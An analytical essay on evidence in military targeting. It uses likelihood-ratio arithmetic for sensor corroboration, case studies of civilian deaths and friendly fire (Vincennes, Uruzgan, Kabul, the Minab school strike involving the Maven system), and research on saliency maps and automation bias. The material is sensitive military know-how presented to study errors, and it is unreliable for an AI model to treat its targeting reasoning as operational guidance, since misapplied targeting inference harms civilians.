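The detector flagged 180 military trucks and 40 others, so a flagged truck had a 0.82 probability of being military. Suppose a second aircraft carries a radar that responds to 80% of military trucks and 10% of others. If the radar's errors are independent of the detector's, it responds to 144 of the 180 military trucks and 4 of the 40 others. A radar response therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds that a flagged truck is military from 4.5 to 36 and the probability to 0.97.

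If the radar repeats the detector's false alarms 60% of the time, perhaps because the metal hoops under a farm lorry's canopy return the same echo as an army truck's, it still responds to 144 of the military trucks, but also to 24 of the 40 others. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33, and the probability is only 0.86.

| Added to the detection | Military trucks that pass | Other trucks that pass | Probability if it supports the label | Probability if it does not |
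|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 171 | 32 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Radar that repeats 60% of false alarms | 144 | 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Independent radar | 144 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The highlight and the error-repeating radar lead to similar probabilities that the target is real because both accompany most of the detector's false alarms (80% and 60%). The independent radar accompanies only 10% of them, so it is far better evidence than the highlight even though it confirms fewer real targets. If the harm of a mistaken attack is nine times the advantage of a correct one, the operator needs a probability of at least 0.9, and only the independent radar justifies an attack.

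Testing the radar alone would not show how many mistakes it shares with the detector. If the radar responds to 10% of the 800 non-military trucks, those 80 trucks could include 4 of the detector's 40 false alarms or 24 of them, and the measured rate would be 10% either way. Engineers have to run both sensors on the same trucks and count the shared mistakes.

The last column shows that if the independent radar does not respond, the truck is as likely to be civilian as military. Consulting a second sensor is therefore useful only if its result can change the operator's decision to attack.

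### Rules that require two sources

American missile-warning crews use a principle called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should detect an attack before commanders treat it as real. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect the missile minutes later. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed a mass Soviet launch. The screens all showed the same attack because the same computers fed them. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert.

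Fighter pilots in the 1991 Gulf War followed a similar rule for firing at aircraft too distant to see. They generally needed both the absence of a friendly reply to a coded query and positive evidence that the aircraft was an enemy type. The F-15C could obtain both indications with its own equipment, but the Navy's F-14 could not, so its crews depended more on controllers elsewhere. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the Air Force, attributes about sixteen of the coalition's roughly forty air-to-air victories to missiles fired from beyond visual range.

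No coalition aircraft shot down another in that war. The Pentagon counted 28 friendly-fire incidents among American forces, which killed 35 people, and nine of those incidents were air attacks on ground troops. The contrast is only weak evidence that the rule helped, because few Iraqi aircraft flew and controllers tracked most of the coalition's. Friendly aircraft also carried transponders, and ground vehicles had no equivalent.

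### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

Several pieces of evidence seemed to indicate a military aircraft. The aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared, and it did not answer radio warnings. A sailor at an identification console read a reply in Mode II, a military transponder mode, with a code that the crew associated with F-14s. Other sailors called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship.

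The tapes contradicted the last two reports. They recorded a steady climb inside a commercial air route and a transponder reply in Mode III, which airliners use. The ship had detected no fighter radar emissions. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that it was not a threat. Fogarty attributed the Mode II reply to the operator, who had left the console set to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved on. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

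The crew had about seven minutes from take-off to launch, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. Several people repeated the label "F-14" from one misread console over the ship's internal voice circuit. Once the crew had heard it, they interpreted later readings in light of it, and the investigation concluded that stress had probably led some of them to distort data unconsciously. They did not treat the missing radar emissions as evidence against the label, because an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

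### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had queried the helicopters in two transponder modes and then flown past to look at them, so they had both electronic and visual evidence.

The first mode gave no friendly reply because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, not the one the Air Force used inside it. The encrypted second mode gave the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and reported Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq operated. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The second pilot could not identify the helicopters but called "tally two", meaning that two were in sight, and the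 lead pilot took this as agreement.

Two sources conflicted with the label. The lead pilot set aside the momentary friendly reply when it did not recur. The crew of an AWACS aircraft, an airborne radar and control post, had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly, but its controllers did not warn the fighters. Scott Snook, an Army officer who analysed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), describes organisations that had drifted so far apart that each assumed another was watching the helicopters.

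Each pilot looked for himself, but both had the same poor training in recognising helicopters, and the same briefing had led them to expect no friendly aircraft there yet. The second pilot had also heard the first say "Hind". A second look under those conditions is much more like the radar that repeats errors than the independent one.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence missiles killed the two crew of a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. In the Tornado's case, two sources wrongly indicated a threat, and their errors had different causes. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado's flight path as that of a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft gave no friend-or-foe reply.

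The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. It thought a power supply fault was the most likely reason the transponder was silent. The wider air picture contained information that would have conflicted with the missile label, but the crew had no direct link to it because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

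Even good corroboration sometimes fails, and failures add up over many encounters. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of possible encounters, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the computer wrongly labels one aircraft in 10,000 a missile and a transponder fails to answer one time in 100. If the faults are independent, they are expected to coincide once in a million encounters, or three times in three million. The board also criticised the transponder system's poor performance and training that taught operators to trust the software.

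### The Minab school and its single record

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 raises a different problem, because the sources that supported it may all have drawn on one old record. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified in May that Minab was the only one of 39 reported incidents that "correlated" with an American strike. Cooper called the site an active Revolutionary Guard base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school building and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

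A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October. Satellite images show that the building had been separate from the base for years. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) lists a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

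Only press accounts, most of them based on unnamed officials, describe how the school got on the target list. According to these accounts, the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still labelled the building as part of the base, and Central Command officers built the target from that entry. Maven is also relevant because it finds potential targets partly by cross-referencing military databases, according to Defense One (2026). EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site and that some of the command's staff trusted its recommendations too much.

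If those accounts are right, the database, Maven's recommendation and the planned coordinates appeared to be three sources but all relied on one observation. Just Security makes the same point about the lawyers, whose review could not have exposed the error if it started from the old classification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date. Five reviewers who read only the entries will approve all 1,000, including the 50 outdated ones. Checking each entry once against current imagery would leave only five outdated entries if the check catches 90% of such changes.

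Corroboration failed in the same way before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Just Security cites as an earlier case of reliance on an outdated map. Thomas Pickering, then a senior State Department official, told the Chinese government that the databases used to check the target also lacked the embassy's current location.

There was evidence against the Minab label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery was taken after the fence went up, and the label was kept even though evidence already contradicted it.

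*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that the targeting platform had built-in alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen cites two sources who said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. A Defense Department official told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

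Human reviewers should also have looked at the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to military experts in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they noticed an anomaly, they would normally have requested a computer-vision comparison of satellite images to look for changes. Semafor could not establish whether anyone did. Under that procedure, the image comparison was the check most likely to contradict the record, but it began only after someone doubted the record.

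### What Central Command changed

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's September reporting on dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

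Of these changes, open-source information is the most promising as corroboration because its errors have little to do with the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The Minab school had its own website and social media accounts. Having Maven reassess a record helps only if it has newer information to compare the record with. Flags help only if somebody has to resolve them before the strike goes ahead. Commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings, if CNN's sources are right. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a school that it flags can remain listed as a naval base until a person changes the entry.

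## Pattern-of-life evidence

A second sensor can help determine whether the object on the road is an army truck, but most sensors show little about what the truck is for. An operator can sometimes learn that by watching it for longer. A pattern of life is a record of the movements, contacts and routines of a person, vehicle or place over time. Analysts use it to infer who someone is or what something does.

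### How analysts build a pattern

Pattern-of-life analysis usually starts from a lead, such as an informant's tip, an intercepted call or a house that fighters have used. Analysts pick a person, vehicle or building to watch, and log movements, meetings and the length of each stay. Drone video supplies much of the record, and intercepts can fill some of the gaps when no drone is overhead.

Analysts also need to know what activity is ordinary. Suppose the truck drives into an army depot at dawn and leaves an hour later. On one morning's video, this looks like a military supply run. After four weeks, the analysts have seen it go every Monday and Thursday, always straight from a bakery, and they conclude that it delivers bread. One morning's video can't show how often a civilian truck would make the same trip, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The extra weeks changed the analysts'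 estimate of that rate.

No fixed period of observation is long enough for every case. A week includes market day and Friday prayers, but a routine that follows the harvest takes far longer to learn.

Analysts then have to infer the target's status from the behaviour they observed. "Men put crates on the truck at the depot" is an observation. "The crates hold rockets" is an inference that depends on the baseline and on other sources. "The truck is a military objective" is a legal conclusion that depends on that inference. A good log records the three separately, because a commander who reads only "truck resupplying fighters" cannot tell which part analysts saw.

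### Identification by characteristics and by behaviour

American air-defence doctrine separates positive identification, which in the joint definition rests on a target's physical characteristics, from procedural identification, which rests on its behaviour, including whether it follows the airspace rules. A missile crew can treat a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder as friendly because it is flying home along an agreed corridor at an agreed height. Iran Air Flight 655's steady climb along a commercial route was behavioural evidence that correctly suggested it was a civilian aircraft. Behaviour can also mislead, as when the Patriot computer mistook a Tornado's flight path for a missile's.

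A corridor works because someone sets its rule in advance. Analysts building a pattern of life have no such rule for how innocent truck drivers behave, so they have to work it out themselves, often in a country they know only from video.

Watching a truck's movements would never be enough for positive identification under the joint definition. American ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan instead defined it as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. Behaviour counts as evidence under that definition and is often the main evidence. Commanders relied on behaviour in both strikes described below.

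### What behaviour can show about legal status

A single image mostly answers the first two of the four questions about the truck: whether something is there, what class of object it is, which truck it is, and whether it is lawful to attack. An unbroken track can answer the third by showing that the truck outside the warehouse is the one that left the depot. Behaviour can also be relevant to the fourth, because it shows how people use an object and what role a person plays.

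When the potential target is a person, the legal questions are whether they belong to an armed group and, if they are a civilian, whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. In its guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts someone as a member of an organised armed group if their continuing function is to take a direct part in hostilities. It therefore considers recruiters and financiers civilians, though the United States defines membership more broadly. Under both definitions, membership is a role that someone holds over time, which a single frame of video cannot show.

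Direct participation concerns particular acts, so a shorter record may be enough. The same guidance contrasts a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position with one who drives it from a factory to a port. Only the first driver has lost protection from attack, although the truck itself may be a military objective on both journeys. The two trucks could look identical in photographs and differ only in their route.

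Even a long record of behaviour is rarely enough on its own to identify someone as a target. A man who visits a commander's house three nights a week may be a courier, a doctor or the commander's brother. Aerial video shows the visits, but the reason for them has to come from another source. When attackers don't know who the people are, they have to infer from behaviour alone that they are targets. The CIA's "signature strikes" in Pakistan relied on this kind of inference, and Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* uses the term as a synonym for pattern-of-life strikes.

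### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At three in the morning, a US special forces team landed with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The village was deserted, and the team overheard radio calls for Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. An American gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading toward the team. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator drone took over.

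The Predator's crew sat in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their findings into a chat window. The crew radioed reports to an air controller beside the ground commander. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the transcripts to follow nearly four hours of this surveillance.

The screeners reported a child near one vehicle at 5.36, and two children soon afterwards. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, describes the crew's irritation at these reports. The pilot passed on "two possible children", who became a single adolescent in later reports. The infrared picture showed cold spots on the men's chests, which the pilot explained as weapons hidden under their clothes. When two passengers seemed to scuffle, the pilot reported the possible use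 of human shields. A crew member took the travellers' stop to pray at dawn as a sign that they were Taliban.

Shortly before seven, two F-15s flew overhead and the vehicles turned west. The controller wondered whether the drivers were trying to flank the troops or avoid them. The screeners wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone, but the crew never passed this on to the controller. When investigators later asked whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, the controller replied that it could have "travelled north".

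A colonel at Bagram Air Field pressed for a strike, citing the vehicles' "pattern of life" several times. He believed they were still approaching Khod, but admitted to investigators that he had not looked at a map. One investigator put the convoy about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the tracking began and 15 when the helicopters struck. (Holder gives 21 kilometres from the village.) A military lawyer at Kandahar, looking at the same video, saw no hostile act or intent, and officers there decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched. The ground commander, who did not know this, sent in two helicopters, which destroyed all three vehicles at 8.46.

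The vehicles held more than 30 civilians, according to the official summary on DVIDS, the US military's media service. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. Holder explains that they were travelling together and in the dark, which the crew found suspicious, as a precaution because they were crossing Taliban territory. The crew had reported three rifles, but the travellers had no weapons. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead and village elders counted 23. The US Army made 23 compensation payments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

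Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). He found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, punished six officers.

Holder attributes the problem to the rules themselves, or to how people use them. To justify a strike the crew needed weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movement, so they searched the video for those things and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be someone else. Holder concedes that one incident cannot show how common this is. But when the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles, which fits Holder's explanation.

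### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Intelligence reports had warned of another attack on the airport and repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla. They also pointed to a compound that planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, were thought to use. According to U.S. Central Command's (2021) timeline, as many as six drones were watching the compound when a white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 that morning. They followed the car for the next eight hours.

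The two men in the car collected a bag there, picked up a third man at 9.05 and drove to an office, which turned out to belong to the aid group. At 11.19 the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, American forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. The match was weaker corroboration than it looked, because many people in a city of millions are unloading something at any given moment.

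*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses the military's investigation, which the New York Times obtained in part through a lawsuit, to show how analysts interpreted the rest of the day. They judged a package to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and thought the car's "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid cameras. Ahmadi was giving colleagues lifts to and from work, and had filled containers with water to take home.

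Accounts of the first stop still conflict. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that the compound was definitely linked to ISIS-K and that militants fired rockets from it the next day. Khan reports that the building was the home of Ahmadi's boss, whose laptop he was picking up, and that the rockets came from a white Toyota about 200 metres away. If Khan is right, the tip about the car was accurate, but the analysts applied it to the wrong car. The Corolla is common in Afghanistan (The Intercept, 2021). If one Kabul car in twenty were a white Corolla, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 20, but among 100,000 cars, 5,000 would match.

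The car backed into a courtyard at 4.51 and the missile hit it at 4.53. The strike team had watched the car for eight hours but the courtyard for only two minutes. They reported two adult men there. When they reviewed the footage later, they found other figures who were partly hidden, and Khan confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children moments before impact. One official had taken a man at the gate for an accomplice, largely because someone shut the gate at once and someone ran across the courtyard. A few days of watching would probably have shown that a family lived there.

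The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises a further review by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. Said recommended procedures to reduce this bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how forces check for civilians.

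McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes Said's view that the short timeline made careful intelligence work difficult. The team followed the car for eight hours, which is very little time to learn a stranger's habits. The team may have had more time than it used, since one person told investigators of new intelligence that the attack had been postponed to the next day, but it feared losing the car.

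### Accurate observations, wrong inferences

Much of what the observers reported in the two cases had really happened.

| Case | What observers saw | What they inferred | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Vehicles travelling together before dawn | Fighters massing | Families and others seeking safety in numbers |
| Uruzgan | Passengers praying at dawn | A Taliban habit | Ordinary morning prayer |
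| Uruzgan | A turn to the west | A flanking manoeuvre | Travel away from the troops |
| Kabul | Stops all over the city | Evasion of cameras | Lifts for colleagues |
| Kabul | Careful loading of the boot | Explosives | Everyday goods, including water |
| Kabul | A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The observations that were themselves wrong concerned people and small objects: the rifles in Uruzgan, the women nobody noticed until after the strike, and the children in the courtyard. Drone video shows these poorly, and they matter most legally.

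Watching for longer can make such errors worse. Suppose that at 8.52 the chance that the car belonged to the attackers was 0.05, and that ten observations followed, each as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance should stay at 0.05. If the observer instead reads each one as slightly suspicious and gives it a ratio of 1.5, the ratios multiply to about 58 and the chance rises to 0.75.

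### Pattern of life and highlight compared

| | Highlight | Pattern of life |
|---|---|---|
| New information gathered | None about the truck | More with every hour of watching |
| Time covered | Usually one frame | Hours to months |
| Bearing on legal status | Almost none, since it concerns the class label | Can show an object's use or a person's role |
| Openness to contradiction | An off-target highlight can cast doubt on the label | Later behaviour can contradict the first belief, if observers let it |
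| Typical error | A convincing patch on a feature that civilian trucks share | Ordinary behaviour that observers read as hostile |

On the first three points the pattern of life is plainly better evidence, since a highlight only reworks a picture the operator already has.

The two kinds of evidence differ less on the fourth point than they seem to. In principle, a suspicion based on a pattern is far easier to contradict, because the suspected rocket truck may spend the afternoon delivering flour. But observers have to accept the contrary evidence, and those who wanted to strike the Uruzgan convoy still considered it a threat when it was driving away from the troops. A highlight at least has a fixed meaning if someone has measured how often correct and false detections produce one. Analysts can partly fix the meaning of a pattern by writing down beforehand what an innocent explanation would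 predict. In Kabul, the explanation that the driver was an aid worker on his rounds would have predicted almost everything the drones saw.

Saliency maps and pattern-of-life evidence typically lead to errors because observers tend to fit both to a first belief. An operator who already believes the truck is military takes a highlighted patch on its canvas as confirmation, much as the crew did when they saw men praying. But pattern-of-life evidence adds observations that someone who doubts the belief can use to challenge it. The screeners and the lawyer at Kandahar reached better conclusions than the crew from the same video. A highlight adds no observations, so people who disagree about it have only the image to discuss.

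### When a detector supplies the tracks

People did the surveillance in Uruzgan and Kabul, but software can do much of this work. A detector draws a box around each vehicle in every frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames into paths. Analysts can then look for patterns in thousands of paths at once, though the record will also contain the detector's errors.

A tracker can mistakenly join boxes from different vehicles. Suppose a truck passes out of sight 20 times on its journey, under trees or behind other trucks, and the tracker picks up the right vehicle again 98% of the time. The chance that it has followed the same truck throughout is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 0.67. The analyst sees one continuous line on the map from the depot to the warehouse even when the tracker has switched trucks, so the track identifies the wrong truck about one time in three.

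A repeated false label does a different kind of damage because it can look like independent confirmation. Suppose the detector mistakes the farm lorry's canvas cover for an army truck's, and the lorry visits the same barn on ten days. The log then shows ten visits by a military vehicle. If the detector's errors were independent from day to day, and it wrongly flagged 5% of civilian trucks, the chance of ten false flags in a row would be about one in ten trillion, and the analyst would be right to feel certain. But the canvas causes the same mistake each time, so the ten detections provide little more evidence than one. The analyst may then mark the barn as a supply point, which makes the next lorry to stop there suspicious too. Human observers in Kabul extended suspicion in the same way, from the compound to the car to the man at the gate.

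The detector also misses things. If it rarely detects children, a courtyard where they play every day will look empty in the record, and after a month of data its emptiness will seem well established.

A saliency map could help with the farm lorry, because an engineer who sees it highlight the canvas every time may guess why the label keeps recurring. It doesn't help when a tracker has swapped two trucks, because the detector may have labelled both correctly and the mistake is in how the tracker linked the frames. To find that mistake, someone has to review the video from the minute the truck spent under the trees.

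## How highlights change an operator's confidence and decisions

The video from the minute under the trees would show whether the tracker swapped trucks, but an operator who already trusts the track has little reason to replay it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that result. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, such as treating the farm lorry as an army truck because the detector drew a box around it, and an error of omission by never looking at a truck because it has no box.

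People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it. The crew had also relied on a misread console, so they put too much trust in one display while distrusting the rest of the system.

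Better detectors do not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator whose detector is nearly always right gets little practice catching its mistakes.

No published experiment appears to measure how saliency maps affect soldiers' decisions to fire. The available evidence comes from volunteers looking at everyday photographs, from doctors, from sonar operators, and from soldiers and civilians who received other kinds of machine advice.

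### Easy images and hard images

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies on how saliency maps affect people's performance. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and 69% used general image collections that laypeople find easy to label. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% had at least one result showing a benefit, 30% had one showing harm and 70% had one showing no effect. These figures overlap because one study can report all three. They don't account for the size of each effect, so they show how mixed the results are but not how much a typical map helps.

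Much of the variation in whether maps helped came from the task. Maps often helped people judge the model, for instance to spot that it relied on a spurious cue, but mostly when the model was wrong. They rarely helped people judge the picture, and then only when the model was right. The operator has to judge the picture, whereas an engineer testing a truck detector is judging the model.

Maps did not make people better at deciding whether an everyday object matched its label, a task people do well without help. The review found little benefit on hard images either. Volunteers estimating a person's exact age from a photograph did no better with a map. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look but could not work out an exact age from wrinkles. Volunteers sorting similar birds or dog breeds did no better overall, and the maps made them worse on pictures that researchers had altered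 to fool the model. They probably did not know the breeds well enough to reject a wrong label. An analyst trying to tell two troop carriers apart in a grainy image could have the same problem.

Highlights usually did not help specialists looking at images from their own field. In one study, they improved doctors' diagnoses only when the patient had the disease, and they led doctors to diagnose the disease in healthy patients. For targeting, these false diagnoses are the more worrying result, because they correspond to identifying a civilian truck as a military target.

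These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. Müller found one use with images where saliency maps consistently helped, which was teaching people to tell similar categories apart. People who received the maps as feedback during training did better on a later test. Saliency maps might therefore be more useful for training imagery analysts than in a targeting cell.

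In the age-guessing study, people did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. In another study, well-placed maps made people agree with the model whether or not it was right. In a third, maps made people agree more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. If operators behave the same way, a neat highlight on the cargo bed could lead them to accept a detection whose low score should worry them.

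The review barely covers finding targets that a person has missed, the task that should suit highlights best. Müller left out the studies of target detection because they compared people who had both a model and a saliency map with people who had neither, so any improvement could have come from the model alone.

### Clinicians and a visibly biased model

Most of the information in the truck calculation came from off-target highlights, so it matters whether people act on them. Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomized trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each participant read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely three diagnoses were. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

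The clinicians first worked on two cases without AI and averaged 73.0% accuracy. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with image explanations | +4.4 points |
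| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with image explanations | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations still lost most of the accuracy that others lost with the biased model alone. Their accuracy fell about two points less, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped moderately or not at all.

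The trial resembles targeting in that trained people weighed an image alongside other evidence and had to decide how far to trust a machine. But they were answering a survey about chest images, with no patient waiting. An operator might find it easier to spot a misplaced highlight on a tree than on a bone.

A smaller study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a similar pattern with a model that works well. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three successive conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it.

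People overlook a model's mistakes partly because they expect it to classify images as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. The 76 people who had no help predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Another 66 people, who saw saliency maps and well-chosen example images, predicted 79% of its correct answers and 44% of its mistakes. The examples may have produced some of the improvement on mistakes. The maps helped people spot errors mainly in familiar categories, where they could tell that the classifier was relying on the wrong features. An operator could probably spot such errors for a truck, but not for an unfamiliar missile launcher.

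### Mine hunters with heat maps

The test of saliency maps closest to a targeting task took place in naval mine hunting. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes trials in which operators classified sonar images of the seabed with help ranging from none to the output of automatic target recognition plus a saliency heat map. The heat maps slowed the operators and did not improve their classifications. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, an earlier account of such trials, lists the measures as the probability of a correct classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions.

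Half of the operators nevertheless saw some use in the heat maps. A navy that chose displays based on operators' preferences might therefore buy a feature that only slows them down.

This was a real military identification task, with software that does much the same job as the truck detector. Unlike a truck, a mine on the seabed stays where it is and has no one inside. A few extra seconds matter little when identifying a mine, but a moving truck may reach cover in that time.

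### What people miss outside the cue

Researchers were studying displays that point to targets long before saliency maps existed. Müller summarises that work, reporting that correct cues reliably improve people's search, while wrong ones make them miss targets that are present and report targets that are not. Such a cue marks where the system predicts a target is, so it resembles the detector's box more than a saliency map.

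A correct cue can also do harm. In an experiment published by Yeh and Wickens in 2001, people searched simulated terrain for hidden targets. Cueing helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. A saliency map may have a similar effect at a smaller scale. A bright patch on the cargo bed may lead the operator to study the canvas and miss a child in the cab or on the roadside, whose presence ought to stop the attack. Nobody appears to have tested this with saliency maps, but researchers could easily do so by putting people in the scene and counting how often operators notice them with and without the highlighting.

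Explanations can also restore trust in an unreliable aid. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable overall. Students who also learned why it might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation was verbal and general, whereas a saliency map concerns a single image, but highlights that make a detector's error look understandable could have a similar effect. An operator who sees that the canvas fooled the detector last time may trust the detector again too readily.

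An aid can also guide a viewer's search without highlighting anything. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017), a paper with a US Army co-author, tested one on people who searched simulated aerial video for a person and judged whether that person held a weapon. The aid tracked the viewer's eyes and recommended moving on when it estimated that more looking would add little, or searching further if the viewer had left part of the picture unexplored. People worked about 1.5 times as efficiently with the aid and were just as accurate. The researchers based the aid's timing on the search for the weapon because people took longer to find the weapon than the person. A highlight on the person might lead a viewer to stop before finding a weapon or establishing that there was none.

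### Whether the pair beats its better half

Armed forces often justify a human check on a detector by saying that the two together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 effect sizes, meaning separate measured comparisons, from 106 experiments in 74 papers.

These comparisons use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better performer of the two, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing from fixed options (g = −0.27), as most identification decisions do. Showing an explanation, or the AI's confidence, made no significant difference.

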